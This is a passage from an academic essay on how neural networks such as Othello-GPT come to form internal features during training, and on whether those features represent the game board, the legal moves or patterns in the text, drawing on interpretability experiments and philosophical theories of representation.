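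Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard property in several ways, which spreads the relevant activity over more directions. Properties present in 10% of examples also explained less variation than those present in 50%, even though the network's outputs were correct for both. These effects are common, but one type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour although it learned shape more slowly.

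A feature's strength is therefore a poor measure of how much a network uses it or how strongly training selected for it. Strength also distorts comparisons between networks. The 2025 paper shows that a network trained on both properties can look very similar to one trained only on the easy property, and very different from one trained only on the hard property. When different Othello models have similar features, the similarity may come mostly from the easier features.

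Learning one useful feature can slow the learning of another, an effect called gradient starvation. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) examines which effects of this competition are common to different versions of gradient descent and which depend on the version. The batch size, which is the number of examples in each training step, can also matter. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured handwritten digits. The networks quickly learned to use colour, and digit shape became more important only later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it.

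Their mathematical analysis predicts that gradient descent on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the property that always gives the right answer. The analysis assumes the network already has a separate part for each property, so it may not apply to every network. But Hermann and Lampinen used the whole dataset at every step in their experiment with bits, which may be one reason the easier property won. What training selects for can therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the data.

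### What checkpoints can show

Checkpoints let researchers look at earlier stages of training directly. If a feature appears only after the predictions improve, it can't have caused the improvement. If it appears first or at the same time, as in the Karel experiments, it might have.

Early checkpoints need careful interpretation. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes an image network learning to tell land birds from water birds. At first, the network classed every bird as a land bird because that was the more common label. A test that compared those predictions only with the type of bird and the background could easily have missed this explanation.

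Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tracked features through the training of two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which have about 160 million and 410 million weights. At each of seven checkpoints, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They treated features from successive checkpoints as the same if they were active on similar tokens.

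Stecher and colleagues found about 50 long-lasting features, which they call carriers, in each model. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the smaller model had 73% of its carriers and the larger one had 59%. After that, each carrier stayed active on mostly the same tokens, but its direction in the network's activity kept changing for most of training. They propose that the first 1% of training largely fixes when a feature is active and that the rest adjusts how the feature affects predictions.

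Some of this result follows from the definition of a carrier. A carrier had to persist through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start, so features that first appeared after step 40,000 could not qualify. Under a stricter definition that required all six, every carrier was present by step 1,000 because that was the first of the six. The smaller model's 51 carriers are also a small fraction of its 2,408 active features at the end. The evidence therefore supports early stability only for a small group of persistent features.

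The carriers contribute to the finished models' performance. Removing all of them from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar group of less persistent features, though the margins of error overlap. In the larger model the figures were 0.52 and 0.14, a clear difference. Nearly all the effect in the smaller model came from carriers with no clear meaning, such as ones for encoding errors and fragments of characters. Removing the 32 carriers that were easiest to interpret raised the loss by only 0.001.

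Stecher and colleagues say that "selection" largely determines the carriers, and suggest that the training data favour features that are active in many contexts. In the smaller model, 43% of the features with the broadest firing patterns at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest. This shows that broad features were selected, but not that they were selected for their breadth, which would require breadth to have caused their survival.

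The survival figures don't show why training kept the broad features. Those features might do something else that reduces the loss. They may also be easier to find again, since the researchers trained a new autoencoder at each checkpoint and ignored features that were active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. About a third of the carriers were already weakly active before training began, so training can't explain why they were there, though it may explain why they grew.

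Even if breadth did cause survival, this wouldn't show that training selected the features for what they track, because features for commas and for the word "the" might be equally broad. Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't establish how the carriers formed. To test whether breadth causes survival, researchers could retrain the models on text in which some features' contexts are more or less common, then check whether those features' survival changes.

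### Block the feature, then let it regrow

Researchers can test the selection claim more directly by changing the training itself. One way is to prevent a feature from forming for a while. For the Othello board, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Train a network normally and use probes to find its directions for the board.
2. Start again from the same initial weights, but remove any activity along those directions at every step.
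3. Train a control network with the same amount of activity removed along unrelated directions.
4. Stop removing activity, continue training, and use new probes to see whether the board returns as the loss falls.

The new probes matter because the network might encode the board along other directions while the original directions are blocked. If it does, that would suggest that the loss favours tracking the board in some form.

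Chen and colleagues did a similar experiment on BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads link words that are grammatically related, such as an adjective and its noun. These links normally appear abruptly, shortly before the model gets much better at grammar. To suppress them, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

L = L(words) + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*).

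Here L(words) is the ordinary loss, γ(*i*, *j*) is the strongest attention between two grammatically related words, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

After 100,000 steps, models trained with the penalty throughout had an ordinary loss of 2.02 and scored 67% on a grammar test, compared with 1.77 and 74% for normal models. When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the links formed earlier and more strongly than usual. When they lifted it much later, the abrupt rise never happened. By then, the models had learned another strategy, which had begun to reduce the loss at about 6,000 steps.

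Regrowth is good evidence that the loss favours a feature or something closely tied to it. A failure to regrow is harder to interpret, because the original feature may do little to reduce the loss once the network has learned an alternative.

The result also depends on what researchers block. In their 2024 experiment, Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one working head in the second layer. The network learned the task whichever head they left, though more slowly than with all eight. So the loss favoured having some head that copied the right label, but not any particular head.

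### Measure the contribution throughout training

Researchers could also measure how much a feature helps at each checkpoint. They would remove it from the network at step *t* and calculate

contribution at *t* = L(without the feature) − L(with the feature).

Tests on the finished network can't show whether a feature already helped with prediction while it was growing. A positive contribution at that stage would show that it did, but removing a feature at an early checkpoint can still push the network outside its normal range. Even if a feature helps, the next training step doesn't necessarily strengthen it.

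*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* measures the strengthening itself. The researchers trained an Othello network, fitted linear probes to it, and then repeated the training exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of games. Let *h* be a probe's reading during the second run and *h*\* its reading from the finished network. They defined the gap between them as

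R = ½(*h* − *h*\*)².

At every training step, they split the change in the weights into three parts, one for each influence described earlier: the direct effect of the next-move loss, pre-caching for later moves, and circuit sharing. They then calculated how much each part reduced the gap.

The direct part clearly helped to form the features for squares whose colour affected the next legal moves (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.4). For other occupied squares, its interval was −4.7 to 2.7, which is consistent with no effect, though the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) and the shared part (2.9 to 9.9) did help to form the features. These results come from one network and 16 central squares, but they are the closest existing measurement of why training strengthened an Othello network's features for the board.

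This method separates the routes by which the loss changed a feature, but not the properties the feature might track. A feature could receive a strong direct push because it tracks a disc's colour or because it tracks something that usually goes with that colour. Researchers could tell these apart by calculating the push separately for games in which the two do not go together, as we could with the two-weight network.

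The same researchers also tested the effect of removing one of these routes. In one task, the first ten tokens were random, and each of the next ten was one of the tokens that had most often followed an A in the first half. To solve the task, a network has to track which early tokens came after an A, although this doesn't help it predict any of the early tokens. When the researchers stopped later losses from adjusting activity at earlier positions, the networks could no longer learn the task, and probes were worse at detecting which tokens followed an A. This is good evidence that the feature normally forms because later predictions use it.

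### Keep the property readable but make it useless

The most informative experiment would change whether a property helps with prediction while leaving it equally easy to compute. A simple version could use short strings of random letters:

1. Generate strings from the letters a, b, c and d, all equally common, and end each with a question mark and a digit.
2. In one set of texts, make the digit 1 if the number of a's is odd and 0 if it is even. In the other set, do the same with b's.
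3. Train a network on each set from the same starting weights.
4. At the question mark, probe both networks, and an untrained one, for both facts.

The two facts are equally easy to compute from the letters. In the first set, knowing whether the number of a's is odd reduces the loss on the final digit by ln 2, or about 0.69, while knowing whether the number of b's is odd doesn't reduce it at all. The second set reverses this. If probes read each fact much better from the network for which it was useful, its usefulness must have caused the difference. If they read each fact equally well from both networks, its presence is probably a by-product. Repeating the experiment from many starting weights would show how reliable the difference is.

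Hermann and Lampinen came close to this design in experiments with images. They trained networks on the same kinds of images but changed whether the label depended on shape, texture or colour. Training generally made the property that determined the label easier to read than in an untrained network, and made the other properties harder to read. This is strong evidence that usefulness affected what the networks encoded, though they learned from labels rather than by predicting the next token.

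In Othello, the poorly encoded DelFlank boards may reflect the same effect, but the two games also had different rules. A better test would add a property to the game that is determined by the moves but doesn't affect which moves are legal. To rule out circuit sharing, the property would have to be useless at every point in the game. Even then, the experiment would show only that usefulness mattered, not whether training selected for tracking the property or for the function that computes it.

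### Which evidence supports which claim?

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the state from a trained network but not from an untrained one | Information | The feature may be a by-product |
| The feature explains much of the variation in activity | Information | Easy, common and early-learned properties are often more prominent |
| Deleting the feature damages predictions | Use, weakly | The deletion may push the network outside its normal range |
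| An edit produces the right predictions for an altered state | Use, and indirectly selection late in training | The feature may first have formed for another reason |
| The feature appears before predictions improve | Selection, weakly | Something else may have caused both |
| The feature regrows after a temporary block | Selection for the feature or something tied to it | A network that finds an alternative may not regrow it |
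| The loss pushes the weights towards the feature during training | Selection for the feature's effect on predictions | The push may come from a correlated property |
| The feature forms when the property is useful but not when it is equally readable and useless | Selection for tracking the property | The property and the function that computes it remain linked |

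## Can any test on the network separate the world from a function of the text?

In an ordinary game of Othello, the board always matches the output of the state function, so a feature that tracks one also tracks the other. We therefore can't use probes or edits to determine which of them mattered during training.

### Two programs and one network

Imagine two programs that write Othello transcripts. The grid program stores an 8×8 grid, picks a random legal move, prints it and updates the grid. The list program has no grid. It prints strings of square names from an enormous list, and by luck they are exactly the games that the grid program would print. The argument then runs as follows:

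1. Each training step depends only on the network's current weights and the tokens in the training text.
2. The grid program and the list program can print the same text.
3. If two networks start with the same weights and train on the same text in the same order, they end with the same weights.
4. Every probe and every edit therefore gives the same result on both networks.
5. So these results can't show that training favoured a feature because it tracked a board. The list program's network has the same feature, and there was no board for it to track.

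The final weights are θ = G(θ₀, *D*), where θ₀ is the starting weights, *D* is the training text and G is gradient descent. The formula doesn't include the source of the text. The two networks also match at every checkpoint, so watching the feature form doesn't help either. If the programs print different games drawn from the same distribution, individual networks will differ by chance, but both programs will produce the same distribution of networks.

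Williams proposes adjusting a language model's activity to match either the real facts, such as which city is each country's capital, or the patterns of words in the text, and then seeing which change improves the model's predictions more. Williams notes that this test works only where the two differ, as they probably do for Australia, which people may mention alongside Sydney more often than Canberra. In ordinary Othello the two never differ, so the test can't separate them.

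The list program is the weakest part of the argument. A program that shuffled the 60 squares would print a legal first move once in 15 attempts, and two legal opening moves once in 295. To print only legal games, it would need a rule for rejecting illegal ones, and that rule would have to account for which discs flip.

A program that chooses moves one at a time has a similar problem. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which inspired the compression and distinction tests of Vafa and colleagues, applies to machines that read a string one symbol at a time and either accept or reject it. It implies that a machine that accepts all legal games and nothing else must be in different states after any two lists of moves that allow different continuations, though it doesn't need to store the board as a grid.

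A program that prints finished strings from a list avoids this, but the list must have a source. If somebody copied it from real games, a board is part of its history. Text with no board behind it would therefore require an extraordinary coincidence. The argument requires only that such a coincidence be possible, so it still establishes a limit on what probes and edits can show.

### What the history of the text adds

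Even if no test on the network can separate the two, there may still be a fact about which one training selected for, because selection happened in the past and may have left no distinctive trace in the network. Similarly, if two frogs had identical nervous systems, no test on them would reveal which one had fly-eating ancestors and which was assembled by chance, but their histories would still differ.

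In a synthetic world, researchers can look at the history directly. They can open the grid program, change the colour of one disc halfway through a game and see which later moves change. Different moves would lead to different training steps. They can't make this change in the list program because it has no discs. The test easily separates the two cases, but it examines the source of the text rather than the network.

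Philosophers of language similarly argue that what a word refers to depends on its history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare a text message about the mathematician Peano with an identical pattern that ants happen to leave in sand. Only the message is about Peano, because only its words have a history that leads back to him. They argue that a language model's training text has such a history too, which may be enough for the model's words to refer to things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* goes further, arguing that two networks with identical weights can differ in what they represent if their histories differ.

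History isn't enough by itself, though. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that this kind of account risks reducing reference to a line from a word back to an object. Features raise a similar worry, because a network that has taken a single training step on the grid program's text has a board in its history but has learned almost nothing about it. So besides using the history to show that there was a board, we need probes and edits to show that the network has a feature that matches the board and uses it.

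Even using both, we can't tell whether training selected the feature for tracking the board or for tracking the state function's output, since the board and the output are links in the same causal chain.

### Is a simulated board a world?

A program generated the random games that Li and colleagues used, so no one turned over a physical disc. Someone might object that the text came from a calculation rather than a world.

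Even Bender and Koller (2020), who are among the best-known sceptics about what a model can learn from text, allow in *Climbing towards NLU* that language can be about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and computer file systems. A letter about a bank balance can be wrong even though the balance is only a number in a computer. Similarly, the grid of a simulated board is a physical state of the computer's memory, and it causes the program to print some moves and not others. That seems to be enough for training to select a feature because it tracks the grid.

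Instead of keeping a grid, a program could store only the moves so far and work out a disc's colour from them when needed. There would then be no lasting board, and the contrast between the board and the state function would largely disappear. With suitable random choices, this program would print the same games as the grid program and so produce the same network. The programmer's choice therefore matters only to the historical question of what the feature was selected for, not to explaining how the network works.

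A physical board has many properties that transcripts leave out. A club that numbered its columns from right to left and played with red and blue discs would produce the same transcripts as any other club. A network trained on the transcripts could at most track what all these boards share, such as which squares lie in a line and which player owns each disc. A simulated board has little beyond these shared properties to track.

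### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's main argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies from statistical patterns. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, but it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to when the other islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, and it can't help when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks.

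Bender and Koller define form as the visible or audible side of language, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that current language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so the octopus in their thought experiment might do better than Bender and Koller predicted. But their claim about meaning doesn't depend only on whether the octopus would eventually be found out.

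Suppose the islanders use the cable to play Othello, each with a board. The octopus could replace one of them indefinitely if only legal play matters, because the moves so far determine which replies are legal. Good advice about a catapult, by contrast, depends on facts about ropes and coconuts that the messages may never mention. But even an octopus that always played legal Othello moves might not know, if it came ashore, which objects were the discs. Its success would be evidence that it tracks the pattern of the board, but not that it knows what the players mean.

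Bender and Koller also imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any examples of what the programs do. They think it couldn't learn to run a program. They accept that unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return, could partly make up for the missing examples if the learner were equipped to interpret them. The Karel texts that Jin and Rinard used are closer to code with unit tests, because they show the grids before and after each program runs. Othello transcripts never show the board, but each move is evidence that it was legal on the board at that point.

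### What Merrill and colleagues proved

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the Java example. In its model, an expression such as `2+6` has a value in a context, which is the text around it. A learner can ask an "assertion oracle", which always answers correctly, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

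The learner μ uses these answers to build a representation μ(*e*) of each expression *e*. A second program, δ, can't ask the oracle anything. It receives two representations and a context κ, and it has to satisfy

δ(μ(*e*), μ(*e*′) | κ) = 1 exactly when *e* and *e*′ have the same value in κ.

If one method achieves this for every language in a class, with no mistakes, the class is emulatable.

Their first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. They call such languages strongly transparent and prove them emulatable. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when their values match. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

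Their second theorem gives a class of languages that no learner can emulate. Each program in these languages checks whether a number *n* is less than a hidden number *M*, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about values of *n* up to 100, and the check was true each time. *M* could be 101 or infinite. The learner has received the same answers in both cases, so it has built the same representations. But when *n* is 101, the check is false if *M* is 101 and true if *M* is infinite, so δ must be wrong in one of the two cases.

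This impossibility result doesn't apply to Othello. The result requires unlimited values of *n* and infinitely many possibilities for *M*, whereas Othello has fixed rules and at most 60 moves. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find *M* by repeatedly halving the range. With a limit of 1,000, that takes about ten questions. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) add that a learner may be able to master a finite language, even a non-transparent one, by going through all the cases.

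The positive theorem doesn't directly apply either. A single Othello move isn't transparent, because the same move can flip different discs in different games. A complete list of moves from the start does have a fixed value, the resulting board, but transcripts provide no oracle for checking whether two lists lead to the same board. The network is trained only on samples of legal moves and can't make queries. It also makes occasional mistakes, and emulation by definition allows none.

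Wu and colleagues tested how far the theory applies to trained networks. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on pairs of logical formulas with equal values, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where T is true and F is false. A probe then classified pairs of new formulas as equivalent or not with 98.8% accuracy, compared with about 50% for an untrained network. The probe worked only when the training text also paired formulas with themselves. When the researchers made the formulas' values depend on context, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

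The most important assumption here is that the environment is closed, meaning that an expression's value depends only on the text. Ordinary Othello transcripts meet this condition. But in a closed environment the state of the world is itself a function of the text, so we can't use either theorem to determine which of the two a feature tracks. To separate them, we need something outside the text that affects the game.

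### One misrecorded move

Recording errors would separate the world from a function of the text. Suppose two people play Othello on a real board while a scribe writes down the moves and sometimes writes the wrong square. The players never see the record, so their later moves depend on the real board.

In one game, Black opens with C5, but the scribe writes D6. White then plays C4 and Black plays C3, and the scribe records both correctly, so the record is D6, C4, C3. As in the earlier comparison of these openings, White can now play B4, C6 or E6 on the real board, but C2, C6 or E6 according to the record.

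Suppose that the scribe writes D6 for 10% of real C5 openings and makes no other mistakes. The two openings are equally common in random play, so given this record, the probability that Black really played C5 is

0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 1/11.

The best prediction gives C6 and E6 one third each, C2 about 30% and B4 about 3%.

If White plays B4, which is illegal according to the record, the scribe must have made a mistake. The network's features might replay the record literally, applying the usual rule for flips even after an illegal move, or they might follow the most probable real board. These two hypotheses give different predictions in this case.

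| | C5 | D6 | Black's legal replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal replay | Empty | Black | A4, A5, B3, C5, E3, F3, F4 |
| Real board | Black | Empty | A3, A5, B3, D3, E3, F3 |

A probe for C5 and D6 would distinguish the hypotheses, and so would the network's next prediction. Black plays A3 or D3 a third of the time. A network that replays the record literally would give those moves almost no probability and have a very high loss, while one that had inferred the real board would have a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. Gradient descent should favour correcting the record, if the network can learn to do it.

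A real experiment would need errors on many squares and at many points in the game. Otherwise, the network could memorise what to do when B4 follows D6, C4 and C3. The errors would also have to be inconsistent. If the scribe always wrote D6 for C5 and C5 for D6, the record would be Othello with the names of two squares swapped, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the text.

The nearest existing evidence comes from mathematics. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks on 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. A network that copied the frequencies in the text would split probability evenly between the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones combined. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0% of that probability, while smaller networks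 showed no preference for it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the network didn't favour the correct solution.

This suggests that networks can partly filter out random errors but often can't filter out consistent ones. The effect might be much larger in Othello, where the real board affects every later move. No later events contradicted Krestnikov's incorrect solutions.

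Krestnikov also found that the method of scoring mattered. In the random-error texts, the largest network preferred the correct solution 87.4% of the time when the alternative was the particular wrong one it had seen, which looks much better than 59.0%. But if a network spreads its probability over many wrong solutions, the correct one can easily score higher than any one of them. An Othello experiment should therefore compare the real board with every board that a recording error could explain.

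Players' mistakes wouldn't help separate the world from a function of the text, because the record still matches the board after a bad move. This is true even for the chess network in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which sometimes played better than everyone whose games it had learned from.

### Why a function of the text would remain

If the experiment worked and the network's features switched to the real board after B4, that would rule out literal replay, but not every function of the text. As with the hidden bit, the network receives only the tokens, so its activity after the record D6, C4, C3 is the same whether Black really opened with C5 or D6. A successful network would track either the board inferred from the text or a belief state over possible boards. The list program could also print misrecorded games by luck, so the original argument would apply again.

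Recording errors would, however, allow a version of Williams's test. In some games, the record might say D6, C4, C3 when Black really opened with C5. The best prediction from the record has an average loss of about 1.90 on White's reply in these games. If researchers edited the network's activity to match the real board, and the edit worked as well as those on Othello-GPT, the loss would fall to about 1.10. The same edit would make predictions much worse in games with the same record where Black really played D6. Since the text and the edit would be the same in both cases, only the real board could explain the different results.

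That would be good evidence that the feature is useful because it matches the real board. But the researchers would have to know the real board to choose the edit and interpret the result, so this wouldn't be a test on the network alone. A network trained on the list program's text would respond the same way if tested on real games. To conclude that matching a board also helped the feature during training, the researchers would still need to know that the training games came from a board.

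## What do theories of representation say these features represent?

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT represents the board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the edits as confirming that the model's board representations affect its moves, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the evidence for an internal representation striking. In this usage, a feature represents the board if it carries information about the board and the network uses it. Most philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong, so a theory has to explain what the feature is supposed to match. Teleosemantic theories try to explain this by the feature's history.

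### From helping with moves to tracking the board

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that Othello-GPT's features have the kind of history that representation requires. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, final version February 2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Their clearest case is a chatbot fine-tuned to give accurate answers. In a blog post about the paper, they suggest more tentatively that pre-training, in which a model only learns to predict text, may sometimes be enough, mainly in formal domains such as board games.

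A 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* sets out the argument about pre-training. Applied to Othello, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A text carries information about whatever shaped it. The board determines which moves are legal, so transcripts carry information about boards.
2. One state of the world can lie behind many different texts. A network that memorised the texts would need far more weights than one that represented the states behind them.
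3. Training therefore favours features that track those hidden causes.
4. Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT has features that track the board, and that it uses them.
5. These features formed because they helped the network predict legal moves. Their function is therefore to carry information about the board, and their accuracy depends on the actual game, not merely on patterns in the text.

The second premise is clearly true of Othello. Rough estimates put the number of possible games at about 10⁵⁸ and the number of boards below 10²⁸, so the average board occurs in more than 10³⁰ games. But a network can do something other than memorise games or track boards. The network trained on championship games usually chose legal moves, yet it failed almost every test of whether it treated different move sequences leading to the same board alike. The loss also doesn't penalise the number of weights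 used, so using fewer matters only if the network would otherwise run out of them or if gradient descent tends to find compact solutions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière support the third premise with a proof that minimising the loss is equivalent to compressing the text as tightly as possible. But the number of bits an ideal code needs to store a move is the loss in different units, so a network that produced the same probabilities without representing a board would compress the games equally well. They add that the best compression follows the causal structure behind the text, which may often be true, but the equivalence doesn't establish it.

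These gaps matter little for Othello-GPT, because researchers found its board features directly. The fifth premise matters more, because it is the step from "helped predict legal moves" to "has the function of tracking the board".

Consider one feature. After C5, C4, C3, the disc on C4 is black, so it belongs to White's opponent. Let the C4 feature be the direction in the network's activity that a probe reads as "the disc on C4 is yours". It helps the network give probability to B4, which is legal, rather than to C2, which would be legal if White owned C4. There are at least three things this feature might represent:

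- **The board:** the opponent owns the disc on C4.
- **The legal moves:** White can play B4 and can't play C2.
- **The tokens:** the moves so far are ones after which the state function assigns C4 to the opponent.

All three were true whenever the feature helped in this position, so its usefulness alone doesn't show which of them it has the function of tracking. An effect can even explain why something persists without being its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who grips an electrified pole and can't let go because of the current. His grip persists because it lets electricity run through him, but conducting electricity isn't the grip's function.

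Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting tokens, from ultimate functions that involve the world, and argue that sensitivity to patterns in text can be a means of fulfilling the ultimate functions. On this view a feature could represent the board, but the argument doesn't show that it does. In a footnote, they say that worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That would be reasonable if they claimed only that the feature represents something. But they also conclude that its accuracy depends on the actual game, which already favours the board over the tokens as what the feature represents, so they need a reason for that choice.

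Their blog post also raises the possibility that what a network represents may be partly "alien" and not match human concepts. "Mine" and "yours" are a mild example, since people watching a game would describe the discs as black and white.

### Could the features represent statistics instead?

Developers pre-train a language model only to predict the next word, and sceptics conclude that it doesn't represent the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* tries to refute this objection, but others find it persuasive. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) doubts that pre-training could supply a function that involves the world, because the task concerns probabilistic relations between words. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) concludes that the features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning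 redirects them towards human beliefs. It also argues that a system can be competent in ways that matter to the world without representing the world, at least where understanding is concerned. A model's ability to make legal moves in a game would therefore not be enough to refute this view.

If co-occurrence statistics are facts about which moves tend to follow which, the experiments are strong evidence against the view that Othello-GPT's features represent only these statistics. The sequences C5, C4, C3 and D6, C4, C3 end with the same two moves, but the disc on C4 has a different owner in each. A network that had learned only which moves tend to go together could not correctly encode the owners of almost all the discs.

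The statistics might instead include the probability of each move given all the moves so far. In random games, the board and the rules determine these probabilities, so a network that had learned them all would play exactly like one that tracked the board. But the C4 feature doesn't correspond to any one of these probabilities. After C5, C4, C3, changing the disc on C4 from "yours" to "mine" replaces B4 with C2 among the legal moves. After C5, C4, when it is Black's turn, the same change replaces B3 with F4. Nanda and colleagues edited each square along the same direction in every game, and the predicted moves were nearly always right for the altered board. So the feature's effect on the probabilities must depend on the surrounding discs, which makes sense if it represents who owns C4 but not if it represents the probability of a particular move.

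A sceptic can still say that the feature represents the output of the state function, which is a fact about the whole list of moves. The experiments don't rule out this interpretation, though that output is a much more demanding kind of statistic than co-occurrence.

### Does the network borrow its connection to the world?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, doubts that teleosemantics applies to language models at all. Philosophers developed the theory for animals such as frogs. A frog whose detector misses flies goes hungry, so the same world that the detector represents also selects it. Training, by contrast, selects a language model for producing adequate text. Any connection the model has to the world is borrowed from the people who wrote the text or rated the answers.

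Cojocariu accepts that a model's internal states can match the structure of the world, as in Othello-GPT, but denies that this is enough for them to refer to it. Cojocariu thinks a photograph of a cat, which preserves the cat's shape and colours, is only a trace of the cat and doesn't refer to it. A language model has an even weaker connection to the world, more like a computer-generated picture of a cat that never existed. Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

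The objection about borrowing is weaker for Othello than for ordinary writing. A program generated the random games, so the network had no human experience to borrow, although the transcripts do come from a process that involves a board. Othello-GPT's features also differ from a photograph of a cat, because gradient descent adjusted them whenever they led to bad predictions, while nothing adjusts a photograph that fails to match the cat.

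Cojocariu also argues that a frog's detector depends on the fly from moment to moment, since it stops firing if the fly disappears, whereas a language model's link to the world lies in the past. But if we give Othello-GPT the moves of a live game, a new move can change the C4 feature immediately. The feature would miss a disc that somebody secretly turned over by hand, just as a frog's detector misses a fly the frog can't see.

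The trip to Mars has an equivalent in Othello. We could train a network on ordinary Othello and then give it games of NoMidFlip, the variant from *MetaOthello* in which only the two ends of a trapped line change colour. After the moves F4, F3, F2, G4, H4, we would expect the network to encode the disc on F4 as black, although it is white in this variant. A frog moved to a pond full of floating pellets would likewise keep snapping at them. Teleosemantics was meant to explain mistakes like these, so they don't show that it fails for networks.

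The remaining difference is that a frog's survival depends on its catches, whereas nothing is at stake for the network. Cojocariu therefore proposes that teleosemantics requires selection to happen in contact with the world. The cases that first made the theory plausible met this condition, but that doesn't show that the theory needs it. Cojocariu grants that, because Shea extends the theory to learning, applying it to language models is plausible at first sight. If learning counts, we need a further reason why an animal's survival should matter to what its states represent.

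### Matching the structure of the board

Coelho Mollo and Millière mostly rely on features that carry information. Williams considers theories on which a set of internal states represents something by sharing its structure. The best-known example is a rat's place cells, each of which is most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected to each other, so the network works rather like a map, and in some models of route planning, rats use it to find the shortest way to a goal.

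Structural matches are too common for a match alone to count as representation. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids. Williams, drawing on Shea, therefore adds two conditions. The system's processing must respond to the internal structure, and its success must depend on how well that structure matches the thing outside. The colours of a person's neurons might mirror something in the world, but they wouldn't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to the colours.

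Othello-GPT has at least two structures of this kind. Lee and colleagues found that the parts of their probe for nearby squares resemble each other, so the probe partly reproduces the layout of the board. But nobody has shown that the network responds to these resemblances, so they may have no effect on its predictions. There is better evidence that the network uses the second structure, the pattern of features across the board. After C5, C4, C3, the C4 feature should raise the probability of B4 only if the network also encodes D4 as "yours" and E4 as "mine", because B4 then traps the discs on C4 and D4. The success of the edits suggests that the network does combine features for squares in the same line.

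The second test is harder because the network's task involves only text, so a purely pre-trained model succeeds by giving probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Williams suggests that the model might still rely on a match with the world to produce them. To imitate somebody who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce errors.

Williams discusses an experiment in which language models became worse at naming a city's country when researchers pushed the models' activity away from the city's true latitude and longitude. Williams points out that the researchers should have measured success by the probability of the answers, not their truth, and that they didn't compare the effect with that of a match to word patterns. The Othello edits largely avoid the first problem, because the next move in a random game is always legal and every legal move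 is equally probable. Researchers could make the missing comparison in Othello by testing the board against the set of legal moves, since many boards allow the same moves. The result might change during a game, because from about move 30 the network sometimes computes the legal moves before the full board.

### Many routes to one disc

Five philosophers have proposed answers to the question of near or far content, and their answers have different implications for the C4 feature. Fred Dretske's answer depends on how many different signals can produce the same state. If an animal could detect a predator only by one smell, its detector might just as well represent the smell. If the animal can use a smell, a sound or a shape, the predator is present every time the detector fires correctly, but no single signal is.

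A huge number of move lists put the opponent's disc on C4. They all contain the token C4, but so do all the lists that put the player's own disc there, and they may share little else. Dretske's reasoning therefore favours the view that the feature represents the board rather than any particular token or short pattern. The evidence for this is that probes read the discs correctly across many different games, and that the network's predictions hardly change when two orders of moves lead to the same board.

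The obvious objection is that the predator detector could represent "this smell or this sound or this shape" rather than the predator. Dretske replied that an animal that learns can keep adding new signals, so the detector has no fixed list to represent, whereas the predator stays the same. This reply is less convincing for Othello-GPT, because its weights no longer change and the move lists have a single rule in common, the state function, rather than an awkward list of alternatives.

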